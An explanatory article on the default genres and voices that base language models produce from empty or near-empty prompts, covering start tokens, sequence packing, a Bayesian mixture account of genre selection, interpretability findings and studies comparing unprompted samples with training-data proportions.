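# Default voices of base language models under empty or minimal prompts

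## What base models are, and what counts as an empty or minimal prompt

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict how a text continues, using an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and other writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as base models. Their developers then train them further on example conversations, human preferences or rewards until they respond as a helpful assistant. This later stage is called post-training, and a base model has had none of it. When a user gives a base model no prompt, or one too short to name a topic or a speaker, it still writes text with a genre and a style. Quite often the text also seems to have a speaker, such as a shop describing a tent or a person in their sixties remembering a hungry childhood.

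Three questions about such output are easily confused: what the training text contained, what a given sampling method tends to produce, and what we can conclude about a character from the samples. If a model keeps writing exam questions, its training data may be full of them, or the sampling method may favour them. Neither explanation requires the model to have the character of an examiner.

### Next-token prediction

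Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Beam, a model that the company Reflection introduced in 2026, has about 152,000 of them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For any run of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and training adjusts the network so that the tokens which really did come next get more of the probability. Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability of a whole text:

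p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens in order, and the vertical bar means "given". The probability of the text is the product, over every position i, of p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens). This equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence, and the model supplies the conditional probabilities on the right-hand side.

To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats, usually until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. Drawing from the full probabilities can give very different text from drawing only from the likelier tokens. A prompt of k tokens fixes the first k places, so the program draws only the tokens that follow. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, describes this as conditioning in the ordinary probabilistic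 sense.

The equation has no term for an instruction or a reply. A base model treats a question as text to continue, and both an answer and a second question are plausible continuations. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) gave base models 900 requests for stories and explanations, and had to wrap each request in a frame that labeled the instruction and the response. The models sometimes finished the response and then invented the next instruction, so the researchers cut the output at that point.

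A post-trained model normally receives its prompt inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. This makes the empty-prompt experiment hard to run. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, found that prompting assistants with a single token produces a greeting and an offer of help. When Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, put the line "Let's think step by step." into a template, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted to think through. Kwon and Zou therefore dropped the template for their main study. But all sixteen of their models were post-trained, and removing the template does not undo that training, so their samples are at best indirect evidence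 about base models.

### What "empty" means in practice

Standard language models compute each prediction from the tokens already in the context. The first factor, p(x₁), is not conditioned on any earlier token, so a model given an empty prompt has nothing to compute it from and needs some input to start.

Many models start from a document-start token, a special token that marks the beginning of a text. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that Llama and Mistral models put one at the front of every sequence, while Qwen and Pythia models do not. Of the five models in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), three have a tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens) that adds a start token. When there is no start token, an experimenter can use the end-of-document token instead, because in the training data the end of one document usually comes right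 before the start of another.

That arrangement comes from packing. Training runs on blocks of a fixed length, and most documents are much shorter than a block. Mansour and Heckel found that documents in C4, a widely used collection of web text, have an average length of 477 tokens and a median of 253. Filling the rest of each block with blanks would waste computing time, so developers commonly join all the documents into one long string, with an end token after each, and cut the string into equal blocks. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how this splits documents, using five toy documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a block length of 8. Three of the five documents are cut, so three of the four resulting blocks start in the middle of a document.

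With real data the proportion is even higher. If documents average 477 tokens and the text is cut without regard to where they begin or end, a cut falls between two documents about once in 480 times. So for a model trained this way without a start token, the first token in a context nearly always came from the middle of a document. A lone word as a prompt therefore doesn't indicate that a document is beginning, unless an end token comes before it.

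Developers differ in how they combine texts for training, which affects how a model handles an empty prompt. GPT-3's blocks of 2,048 tokens held several texts with a separator between them, and its developers let the model attend across the separators, according to *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021). Each new text in a block therefore had unrelated text before it, and a separator with nothing in front of it was an unusual input. Other developers mask the earlier documents, a scheme that *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) sets out formally. Beam's developers do this too, and in pretraining they also leave the first token of each new document out of the loss, the score that training tries to reduce. On a plain reading, Beam's pretraining did not train it to predict how a document opens, which is the prediction an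 empty prompt requires. In mid-training, a later phase that gives extra weight to selected data such as mathematics and code, they switched to a method that keeps documents whole.

Removing the start token can greatly worsen a model's predictions, depending on how the model was trained. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports experiments on models trained from scratch under different packing schemes. When a start token had always come first in the block during training, removing it at test time raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from about 15 to about 1,900, which made the predictions close to useless. A model trained without a start token had a loss of 2.69 with a special token in front and 2.70 without.

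Released models differ in how much they depend on a start token. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) warns that Gemma models get substantially worse without theirs. But when Peng and colleagues removed the start token, the loss rose only from 2.66 to 2.79 for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 2.44 to 2.39 for a Mistral model. They trace Llama's tolerance to a mechanism in its first two layers that picks out the first token, whether or not it is a special token.

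If developers put the start token at the front of each block, and blocks open mid-document, then the token has mostly marked the start of a block, and a model may respond to it with text that reads like the middle of an article. The term "empty prompt" therefore covers several slightly different inputs. These conventions may explain part of any difference between two models' empty-prompt output, and a sampling study that does not report which token it used is hard to compare with another.

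### A ladder of weak prompts

A truly empty prompt is awkward, so researchers use a range of nearly empty ones. Each row in this table gives the model more context than the row above it.

| Prompt | Example | What it already gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Document-start token | the token alone | that a document, or a training block, begins |
| Random single token | "The" | often the language, and some odds on the genre |
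| Punctuation | a lone full stop | very little, though it is an odd way to begin |
| Neutral opener | "Actually," | English prose, probably in reply to somebody |
| First-person stem | "My job is to" | a speaker, with a role to describe |
| Open question | "Tell me about yourself" | a speaker, a listener and a request for autobiography |

A model can clearly favor certain kinds of text even when the prompt is only the start token. Llama3-8B tended to write code or open with a question. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) mentions this as a nuisance, since the researchers wanted ordinary sentences.

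When the prompt is a single random token, much depends on how the token is sampled. A token drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary would often be a fragment that rarely starts a text. Mansour and Heckel instead sampled from the tokens that begin sequences in each model's own training data, and generated 8,192 texts from each of three base models. The training data supplies the missing first-token distribution, p(x₁), and the model generates the rest. This method requires access to the training data, which most developers do not provide.

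Kwon and Zou wrote 36 neutral openers, six in each of six styles, with no names or specialist words. The styles included punctuation alone, conversational phrases such as "Actually," and article-like phrases such as "This article presents,". Even with such neutral wording, the topics varied by style. The article-like openers led to more text about medicine and biology, while the conversational and punctuation-only ones led mostly to mathematics and programming.

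The point where a very short prompt stops can also skew what follows, because the end of a prompt forces a boundary between tokens, as *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains. After the prompt "Hello wor", a reader expects "ld", but OLMo2-1B has in effect learned not to continue that way because its tokenizer does not split "Hello world" at that point. Prompts that stop at the end of a word avoid the worst of this problem, though a stray space after the last word can bring it back.

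A first-person stem makes the output very likely to have a speaker. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent the assistant character, gave the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B stems such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". It used this form because base models have no training in taking turns. Such stems make the models very unlikely to produce the tables, listings and program code that they might write from a start token, and "My job is to" also favors speakers who have jobs.

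In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) collected about 10,000 life stories from language models, to stand in for survey respondents. They put "Tell me about yourself." after the label "Question:" and let the model continue after "Answer:", at temperature 1. They kept the wording plain because academic phrasing shifted the answers towards more educated speakers. They report that post-trained models gave short and evasive replies to such requests. *Anamnesis* (2026), a survey-simulation platform built on the same approach, still takes its life stories from base models. However, as a test of what a base model writes by default, this prompt steers the model strongly, because the two labels alone suggest an interview or a questionnaire.

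### Voice, speaker and character

The voice of a passage is the combination of genre, register and speaker that it implies. Genre is the kind of document, such as a recipe, a forum post or a licence agreement. Register is the level and manner of the language, such as formal, chatty, technical or promotional. Persona is a narrower term for the traits, values and style that an implied speaker keeps throughout a text. A persona takes some length to establish, so a passage of twenty tokens can hardly show one, though it can have a voice.

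"Speaker" is ambiguous because a text can have an author, a narrator and characters, and they need not agree. In one of Moon and colleagues' samples, the narrator is in their sixties, grew up poor in the backwoods and says they are happy with their life. The mother, who spends the narrator's allowance on roses when the family needs bread and milk, is a character. No real person wrote the sample, but it has an implied author, the one a reader would infer from the text. That author might be the narrator answering a survey honestly, or a thirty-year-old novelist inventing the whole story. Moon and colleagues treat the narrator's traits as the author's, which suits their purpose of simulating respondents. However, base models learn from fiction as well as memoir, so a bitter narrator can have a cheerful implied author.

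Much text, such as code, price tables and multiple-choice questions, has no evident speaker. Readers can tell hardly anything about who wrote it.

The character prior is the distribution over implied speakers in a model's output before the prompt gives evidence about who is speaking. Suppose that 60 of 100 samples from a start token are code and tables with no implied speaker, and that 20 of the other 40 sound like advertisers. Advertisers then make up a fifth of all samples and half of those with a speaker, and both figures are correct. Only the emptiest prompts come close to measuring the character prior, since even "My job is to" gives weak evidence about who is speaking. The result also depends on how the experimenter samples, so the prior is a property of a model's output under stated conditions.

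"Simulators" (janus, 2022) introduced the terms usually used to distinguish a model from the speakers in its text. The essay calls the model a simulator, meaning a general rule for continuing text, and calls the people and things that appear in the text simulacra. Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern everything a person does. When a person fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the person rather than to those laws. Similarly, a narrator can want revenge without the model wanting anything, and the next sample from the same model can feature the narrator's victim.

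## How a few tokens select a genre and a speaker

A text that opens with "I" is very unlikely to be a computer program and fairly likely to be a diary entry. The usual explanation of default voices relies on such inferences. It treats a base model as a mixture of the kinds of source in its training text, and each token in the context as evidence about which kind the text comes from. A voice emerges once the evidence favours one kind strongly enough.

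### The mixture formula

p(x | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) × p(x | z, c)

Here c is the context (the prompt plus anything generated so far), x is the continuation, and z is a kind of source. For each kind of source, the formula multiplies the weight that the context gives it by the chance that such a source would continue with x, then adds up the results. A source can be a person, an encyclopedia page with forty editors, or a weather station that prints its own readings.

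The weights come from Bayes' rule:

p(z | c) = p(z) × p(c | z) / p(c)

An empty prompt provides no evidence about the source, so the weights are p(z), the prior shares of the sources. A single token can change them a lot. The following numbers are invented.

| Source | Share before any prompt | Chance of opening with "I" | Product | Share after "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web article | 50% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 22.7% |
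| Question and answer | 20% | 0.02 | 0.004 | 18.2% |
| Code | 15% | 0.0001 | 0.000015 | 0.1% |
| Fiction | 10% | 0.03 | 0.003 | 13.6% |
| Personal narrative | 5% | 0.20 | 0.010 | 45.4% |

The products add up to about 0.022, which is the overall chance that a text opens with "I". Dividing each product by that total gives the last column. Personal narrative rises from 5% to about 45%, and code falls to nearly zero. Web articles are so common that they still make up nearly a quarter of the total, even though only one in a hundred opens with "I".

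Someone who prompted this imaginary model with "I" and counted the results would overestimate ninefold how often it writes autobiography by default. Other first-person stems, such as "My job is to", could lead to the same kind of overestimate.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) applies the same update to two groups of sources, one well-behaved and one badly behaved, but the arithmetic works for any division into two. The update multiplies the odds between the groups by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the prompt. Personal narrative starts at odds of 5 to 95 against everything else. It is about 16 times as likely as the other sources, taken together, to open with "I", so the odds become roughly 5 to 6.

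These ratios multiply from one token to the next, so a few tokens can be enough to select a source. If three tokens are each ten times as likely under one source as under the rest, that source's odds rise a thousandfold. A source that started with a thousandth of the weight would then have about half.

### What the formula leaves out

A network uses one set of weights to compute next-token probabilities for all text, from recipes to court rulings, and stores no list of sources. Analysts sort the text into categories, which overlap. For example, a question on a medical forum can contain a page of personal narrative.

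The formula is also a weaker claim than it looks because, as Wolf and colleagues note, one can always write an unprompted model as a weighted sum by introducing a hidden variable, such as the source of each training text. The equation would still hold if the texts were sorted by the first letter of the author's surname. The substantive claim is that sorting by genre and speaker describes the model well, so that a continuation tends to stay with one source and the context shifts the weights roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

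Theorists have shown that this can happen in simplified settings. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, studied why a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They assumed that each training document has a hidden "concept", which sets the behaviour of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens. They also assumed that the language model fits this training distribution exactly. Under these and some further conditions, they proved that the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to the right one as examples accumulate in the prompt. The most important condition is that the concepts differ enough to be told apart using the examples.

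Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples. It stayed flat when the training text had only one concept, and the networks failed when the text had random transitions or when the prompt came from a concept they had never seen. The networks therefore needed documents that each kept to one concept, not just variety in the training text.

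One of their results is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the theory. In one setting, a 16-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, predicted the training distribution about equally well, with losses of 1.33 and 1.35. Yet the transformer got 85% of the prompted answers right and the LSTM 96%. The prompts combined unrelated examples, which made them unlike any training document. Evidently, two models that predict ordinary text equally well can make different predictions when the context is unusual, and an empty prompt is often unusual too.

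The theorem covers hidden Markov models under stated assumptions, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) warns against reading it as a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts. For real base models, the mixture account is an approximation that must be justified by its predictions.

### How a sample settles on one voice

Once the program has drawn a token, that token joins the context and counts as evidence exactly as if a user had typed it. Suppose the invented model has written "I" and next draws "remember", which has a probability of 0.02 in personal narrative, 0.01 in fiction, 0.002 in web articles and 0.001 in questions and answers. The probability of personal narrative would then rise from 45% to 82%. If the program instead draws "need", which suits somebody asking for help, the result changes. With a probability for "need" of 0.03 in questions and answers, 0.01 in web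 articles and 0.005 in both personal narrative and fiction, questions and answers would become the most likely genre, at 51%. Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can therefore start to develop different speakers by the second word.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) stresses that a model starts with no commitment to any particular set of beliefs. Each sampled token adds information about the speaker, partly by chance. In his example, the model is partway through a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas have some property. If the next word happens to be "sentient", a plausible continuation has to come from the kind of author who believes rutabagas are sentient, however rare such authors are.

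Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and a third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author and no byline. He trained an LSTM on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and then sampled from it. Of the samples, 31% were consistent with the first type of author and 33% with the second. The remaining 36% were consistent only with the authors who believed everything. The encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, but the model had learned to keep each article consistent with the beliefs of one type of author.

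This explains how single samples can be consistent while the collection stays varied. In an exact mixture with ancestral sampling, the sampled tokens cannot change the shares on average. In the invented example, 2.2% of unprompted samples open with "I" and 45% of those are personal narratives, which is about 1% of all samples. Another 4% are personal narratives that open with some other word, so the total is still 5%, as it was before any sampling.

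Truncated sampling doesn't guarantee this. In the extreme case, always choosing the most likely token produces the same text every time, so every sample has the same voice.

If the shares do hold steady, unprompted sampling measures the model's prior, meaning the distribution it starts from before it has any evidence. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, used this method on transformers trained on sequences from a two-step process, which first draws a hidden rule from a known prior and then generates tokens by that rule. They ran the trained model 5,000 times with no prompt, for 2,000 tokens each time, and inferred the rule behind each run from its token counts. They then checked the recovered distribution against the true prior and used the samples in place of it. The rules were about as simple as biased coins and small transition tables, and Baker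 and colleagues say that the mixture account is exact only for an idealised model. Still, this is the cleanest demonstration that sampling without a prompt can reveal a model's prior.

A large language model's average prediction can change after it generates items itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, compared a model's prediction for the next item in a series with its average prediction after it had invented several items. The invented items contain no new information about the world, so a consistent Bayesian predictor's two predictions should match. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed some of the tests. They could pass on short runs but drifted on longer ones.

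Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found nearly the reverse pattern. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. Its average prediction shifted over roughly the first five answers, then stabilized. Putting five independently drawn answers into the prompt removed most of the shift. The model was instruction-tuned and was prompted to produce repeated answers, so the result may not carry over to a base model writing freely.

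Neither experiment measured genres or speakers. But if voices drift in the same way, the mix of voices will differ between the beginning and end of a long sample, and a count based on whole texts will not match one based on opening sentences.

### Genre inside the network

The formula describes a model's outputs. A network could fit it fairly well without representing genre or author internally, so researchers have looked for such representations directly.

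In Andreas's toy model, a linear classifier identified the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the generated text fitted that type. Andreas also recounts a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that neuron at one extreme or the other changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

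For larger base models, the most direct evidence on genre comes from *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (October 2026), which studied GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper scored texts from 1 to 5 for how story-like they were, averaging ratings of how prominent the characters are, how clearly events follow one another, and how vivid the setting is. It then searched each model for parts whose activity rose with the score, using a language model's ratings of 13,530 short texts from 18 genres. It set aside 394 texts with human ratings to check the result.

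The clearest results came from features, which are patterns of activity that a separate tool called a sparse autoencoder picks out. In Llama, the search found 1,211 of them, about 0.1% of the total. Switching them off made the model worse at predicting text, and the effect was larger for more story-like text (a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.04 for the same number of random features). The figures were similar for Gemma and GPT-2. Individual neurons showed the same pattern somewhat less strongly in the two larger models, and attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, hardly showed it at all.

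Switching off the features also changed what the models wrote. In Llama's output, the rating for characters fell by 1.53 points and the rating for events by 1.20, while switching off random features made almost no difference. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the unaltered model wrote about a rider who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. It wrote something closer to a manual when only the character-related features were switched off, beginning "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience".

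General damage to the models is a poor explanation because the losses were selective. Accuracy at choosing the right ending for short English stories was lower than when random features were switched off, by 9.1 percentage points for Gemma and 6.4 for Llama. Neither model showed a comparable loss on elementary science questions.

A model may detect stories partly from the rhythm of their sentences. Automatic descriptions of several of these features mention punctuation and the ends of sentences, and one such feature in Gemma had a correlation of 0.86 with the story score. This is not a serious problem for the mixture account, because the placement of full stops is also evidence of genre.

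The bigger limitation is that the prompts named the genre. The experiment shows that base models have internal machinery for writing a story once the context calls for one, but it did not measure how active that machinery is when the context is empty.

### Asking a model to define nothing

In 2023 an independent researcher began asking GPT-J, an open base model, to define "ghost tokens". A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and ghost tokens were random points in the embedding space that matched no real word. A few themes came up oddly often. Many definitions described people who did not belong to some group, and others described small round objects or holes.

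The researcher then ran the same test on fifteen more base models. The phrase "a person who is not a member of the clergy" turned up in nine of the sixteen.

The GPT-4 base model gave the clergy definition even without the random points, when prompted at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token, for a typical definition of an empty pair of quotation marks. One of the OpenLLaMA models did the same. Two Pythia models answered with a person who is not a member of the Mormon church, giving the church's full official name. The researcher had expected definitions of emptiness or silence. The results looked like a universal and rather eerie default, and the researcher wondered in the write-up whether the models were using some private code to organise their picture of the world.

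A more mundane explanation probably accounts for most of this. A prompt that asks for "a typical definition" strongly indicates the genre but gives very little information about the word. In the formula, it shifts nearly all the weight onto dictionaries. The model then has to write an entry without being given a headword, so it produces what dictionary entries have in common. Many entries define a noun by putting it in a class and adding a condition, as in "a person who" or "a small, usually round piece of".

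When a model always chooses the most likely token, each word in "a person who is not a member of the" is a safe choice given the words before it, and few continuations are left by the end of the phrase. "Clergy" is an obvious one, since dictionaries define a layman as "a person who is not a member of the clergy". The mention of Mormons may also come from dictionaries, which record that Mormons have traditionally called outsiders "gentiles". At a temperature of 0.33, the GPT-4 base model several times defined the empty string as a person outside one's own religion and added that Mormons and Hindus use the word this way. This looks very much like a dictionary entry for "gentile" with the headword missing.

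Other details fit this reading. Random embeddings and empty quotation marks are very different inputs, but both appeared in requests for a definition and got similar answers. A small model called cosmo-1b, trained mostly on synthetic text, answered the empty string with "the set of all functions from X to Y", which is also a definition, apparently from a mathematics textbook. When the researcher gave the GPT-4 base model a longer prompt that led it towards naming a church, over 30% of the outputs named the Mormon one. None did when the prompt used single quotation marks instead of double ones, which would be surprising if the answers reflected a deep universal preoccupation.

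Shared training data probably also accounts for some of the agreement between models. GPT-J and the Pythia models were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile.

The dictionary explanation does not account for which political parties the definitions named. They were almost always communist parties, and never the Democrats or the Republicans. The reason may simply be that "member of the Communist Party" is a stock phrase in English, but nobody has checked.

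Sampling at temperature 1 would test whether the repetition comes from always taking the most likely word. If it does, the definitions should spread out over many kinds of entry. A second test would put the same empty quotation marks into a different frame, such as a request for a recipe. If the dictionary explanation is right, the clergy should disappear and a very average recipe should take their place.

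### A model that reads its own output

In a small pilot study, an experimenter tested how little prompting it takes to make the base version of Llama-3-8B talk like an assistant or state goals. The experimenter gave the model a short header and repeatedly fed its output back in as the next input, with about twenty runs per condition. With an empty prompt or a single token, the model mostly repeated itself. After the header "You are a helpful assistant." it first repeated that sentence and then moved on to statements such as "I will fire my entire staff." After another header, it wrote "The poem is poem."

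The experiment can't support the experimenter's conclusion that base models lack coherent organisation of their own until a prompt supplies a role. It used a compressed copy of the model, with weights rounded to about four bits each, which may have changed the model's behaviour. As the experimenter acknowledged, text from the command-line program had also leaked into the empty-prompt runs, so they weren't empty.

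The scoring relied on simple text patterns. In the published examples, the word "task" or any line that begins with "first" counts as a sign of initiative, so a recipe with a line starting "First, preheat the oven" would count too. None of the example patterns for taking on a role matches "You are a helpful assistant", the sentence the model kept repeating.

The pilot's most serious flaw is that it fed each output back to the model as the next input. Any repetition in that input is evidence that the document is repetitive, so the model will probably repeat more in the next round. The pilot therefore measured what the model writes after twenty rounds of feedback, which can be very different from what it writes first.

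## Whether unprompted samples reproduce the training text

If a tenth of a model's training text is computer code, about a tenth of what it writes without a prompt should be code. Baker and colleagues found this kind of match, but only in small networks trained on very simple rules. Whether the match holds for real language models affects how we should interpret any default voice. A model that keeps writing advertisements was probably trained on a lot of them if the match is good, but if it is poor, the advertisements may come from the sampling method or a quirk of the network.

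### Why the shares should match

A model that has the shares wrong pays for it during training. Suppose that a tenth of all training documents are code, but that at the start of a document the model gives code a probability of one fifth. It could halve the probability of every piece of code and raise the probability of everything else by an eighth to compensate. That would lower its average loss per document by

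0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.2) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.8) ≈ 0.037

A model with the lowest possible loss would write code, recipes and sermons in the same proportions as its training text, because any mismatch would raise its loss. This assumes ancestral sampling, in which the program draws each token from the model's full, unaltered probabilities.

Real models never reach the lowest possible loss. At a typical loss of 2.5 per token, a 500-token document has a total loss of 1,250, and correcting the share of code in the example would reduce that total by only about 0.003%. It isn't obvious that training would achieve so small a reduction.

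Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a reason to think that unprompted samples would match the proportions of the training text. They sort a model's possible outputs into classes and prove that the model is calibrated over those classes exactly when no corresponding reweighting of its outputs can lower its loss. They assume that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement. On their account, a reweighting is easy to learn if the model can predict the probability of each class before it starts writing. An empty prompt seems to meet this condition well, because the correct probabilities are the same every time and the model could store them as constants.

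They repeatedly sampled answers to questions at temperature 1, grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and compared the largest group's share of the samples with how often its answer was right. Base models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. When 70% of a model's samples agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. Calibration was unreliable after post-training. It was also unreliable when the models reasoned step by step before answering, as the theory predicts, because a model can't easily predict its answer before doing the reasoning.

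These results make it more plausible that the genres of unprompted samples match those of the training text, but they do not establish it. Calibration is averaged over many prompts, and the empty prompt is just one, and often unusual. Beam's developers also left each document's first token out of the loss, which weakened the incentive for a match.

### Models trained on a single corpus

Mansour and Heckel tested whether unprompted samples from real models match the training text. They began with the differences between seven public corpora, all filtered from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Two machine-learning researchers who had studied examples from two of the corpora, C4 and FineWeb, could tell them apart only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network with 160 million parameters, trained on examples from each, was right about 87% of the time.

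The network used several kinds of clue. Stripping out line breaks, bullet points and similar formatting cut its accuracy to 72%, and a classifier that saw only word counts reached 63%. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the texts and dropped unnecessary formatting, accuracy fell to 66%. Some of the clues are crude, such as the line breaks that DCLM-Baseline's text extraction tool very often put between sentences. FineWeb-Edu consists mostly of science and education material because its developers filtered for educational text.

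Mansour and Heckel tested whether these marks also appear in text that models generate. They used three base models, each trained on one corpus: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and FineWeb-Edu-1.8B on FineWeb-Edu. Each model generated 8,192 test sequences from a single opening token. A classifier trained only on real text then assigned each sequence to one of the three corpora. It was right 89.15% of the time, compared with 89.76% on real text and 33% for guessing.

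The published samples suggest what the classifier was recognising. In one, Falcon-7B wrote an estate agent's listing for a house in Langley with a gas fireplace and a covered patio, ending with an invitation to call for a viewing. In others, DCLM-7B wrote a student's post about a mathematics exercise, and FineWeb-Edu-1.8B wrote a health article about malformed blood vessels in the brain.

However, the 89% figure is weak evidence about how often each kind of text appears in the samples, because the classifier's accuracy measures only how closely each sample resembles its source. If Falcon-7B had written nothing but property listings, the classifier might still have assigned every one of them to RefinedWeb. Mansour and Heckel describe a related problem. If two corpora contain the same two kinds of text in different proportions, a classifier that looks at one text at a time can do little better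 than guess from the proportions, since the text could have come from either corpus.

The samples also differ detectably from real text. Classifiers trained to distinguish each corpus from its model's output were 89.6% to 89.8% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Another classifier distinguished the three models' outputs from one another with 95.59% accuracy, higher than the accuracy for distinguishing the real corpora from one another. Each model probably adds patterns not found in its corpus.

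A careful reader can spot some of the differences. The student in DCLM-7B's sample says that the line through (1,0) and (2,4) is y = 2x − 1, which passes through neither point. The health article says that "acquired" malformations are usually present at birth. Both samples are convincing in genre and voice despite these errors.

Post-training makes a model's samples harder to trace to its training corpus, but a classifier can still usually do it. In a two-way test between RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, the classifier identified the correct corpus for 99.0% of real texts, 97.4% of samples from the two base models, and 89.1% of samples from post-trained versions of those models.

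### A test with a known mixture

Testing the shares directly requires a model whose training mixture is public. For *SlimPajama-DC*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained several 1.3-billion-parameter models on different combinations of sources, each on 330 billion tokens, and published the proportions. Mansour and Heckel used two of these models, one trained on four sources and the other on seven. The table gives the true share of training tokens from each source.

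| Source | Four-source model | Seven-source model |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 75.8% | 52.2% |
| C4 | none | 26.7% |
| GitHub (code) | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| Books | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| Scientific preprints | none | 4.6% |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | none | 3.3% |

These shares reflect the developers' decisions as much as they reflect the web. Common Crawl made up 72.6% of RedPajama, the larger collection from which SlimPajama comes, but 52.2% of SlimPajama, mainly because it contained so many duplicates that were removed. Shen and colleagues also trained their models on some sources, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, more than once. The question here is whether samples match the text used in training, including these repeats.

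Each model generated 2,048 sequences from one random token, and a classifier trained on real text from the same sources sorted them by source. With this sample size, chance would shift the estimate for a source like Books in the four-source model by about 1.2 percentage points either way, and the estimate for Common Crawl by about two. Mansour and Heckel found that the estimated shares were close to the true shares for most sources. The exceptions they report are C4 and Common Crawl in the seven-source model, where the classifier assigned some Common Crawl text to C4.

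Three of the seven-way classifier's labels were for sources that the four-source model had never seen: scientific preprints, Stack Exchange, and C4. When the classifier sorted this model's output, it assigned almost none of it to the first two, but it labeled some of the web text as C4.

Mansour and Heckel consider this confusion unsurprising because C4 is a filtered subset of Common Crawl, but that may not fully explain it. Shen and colleagues removed near-duplicates across sources as well as within them, so the two parts of SlimPajama should share few pages. Mansour and Heckel's classifier was also right 98.25% of the time when it sorted real RedPajama text into six sources, including C4 and Common Crawl. Even if all its errors were between those two, it would have misclassified only about 5% of their text. Perhaps the models write slightly tidier web text than the crawl they learned from,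 which would make it look more like C4. Comparing the misclassified samples with real pages from both sources could settle this.

The result also depends on whether shares are measured in tokens or documents. The published figures are shares of tokens, and a book has far more tokens than a web page. If a book has 100,000 tokens and a Common Crawl page has 1,000, then books, which are 7.9% of the four-source model's training tokens, are only about 0.1% of its training documents. If the model had started a new document each time, only about two of its 2,048 sequences should have come from books.

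Yet the estimates came close to the token shares, probably because the training text was packed into blocks. The chance that a random block starts in the middle of a book is roughly books' share of tokens, and a lone token with nothing before it looks like the start of a block. A model that starts from a true document boundary might produce far fewer books, even if it was trained on the same text.

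This experiment is the best evidence that unprompted samples can reproduce a training mixture. However, it used only two small models, and Mansour and Heckel do not state the temperature, truncation or sequence length. The source labels are also broad. "Common Crawl" includes text by estate agents, preachers and angry customers, so a model could produce the right share of web text but twice the web's proportion of preachers. The experiment does not test whether an implied speaker's traits match those of real authors or stay the same over a long text. The classifier processes at most the first 2,048 tokens and gives each sequence a single label, so it would not detect a gradual change of speaker.

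In *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) drew 100,000 samples from MAP-Neo 7B, a base model with a documented training mixture. They prompted it with only the document-start token, sampled at temperature 1 without top-k filtering, and sorted the output by domain.

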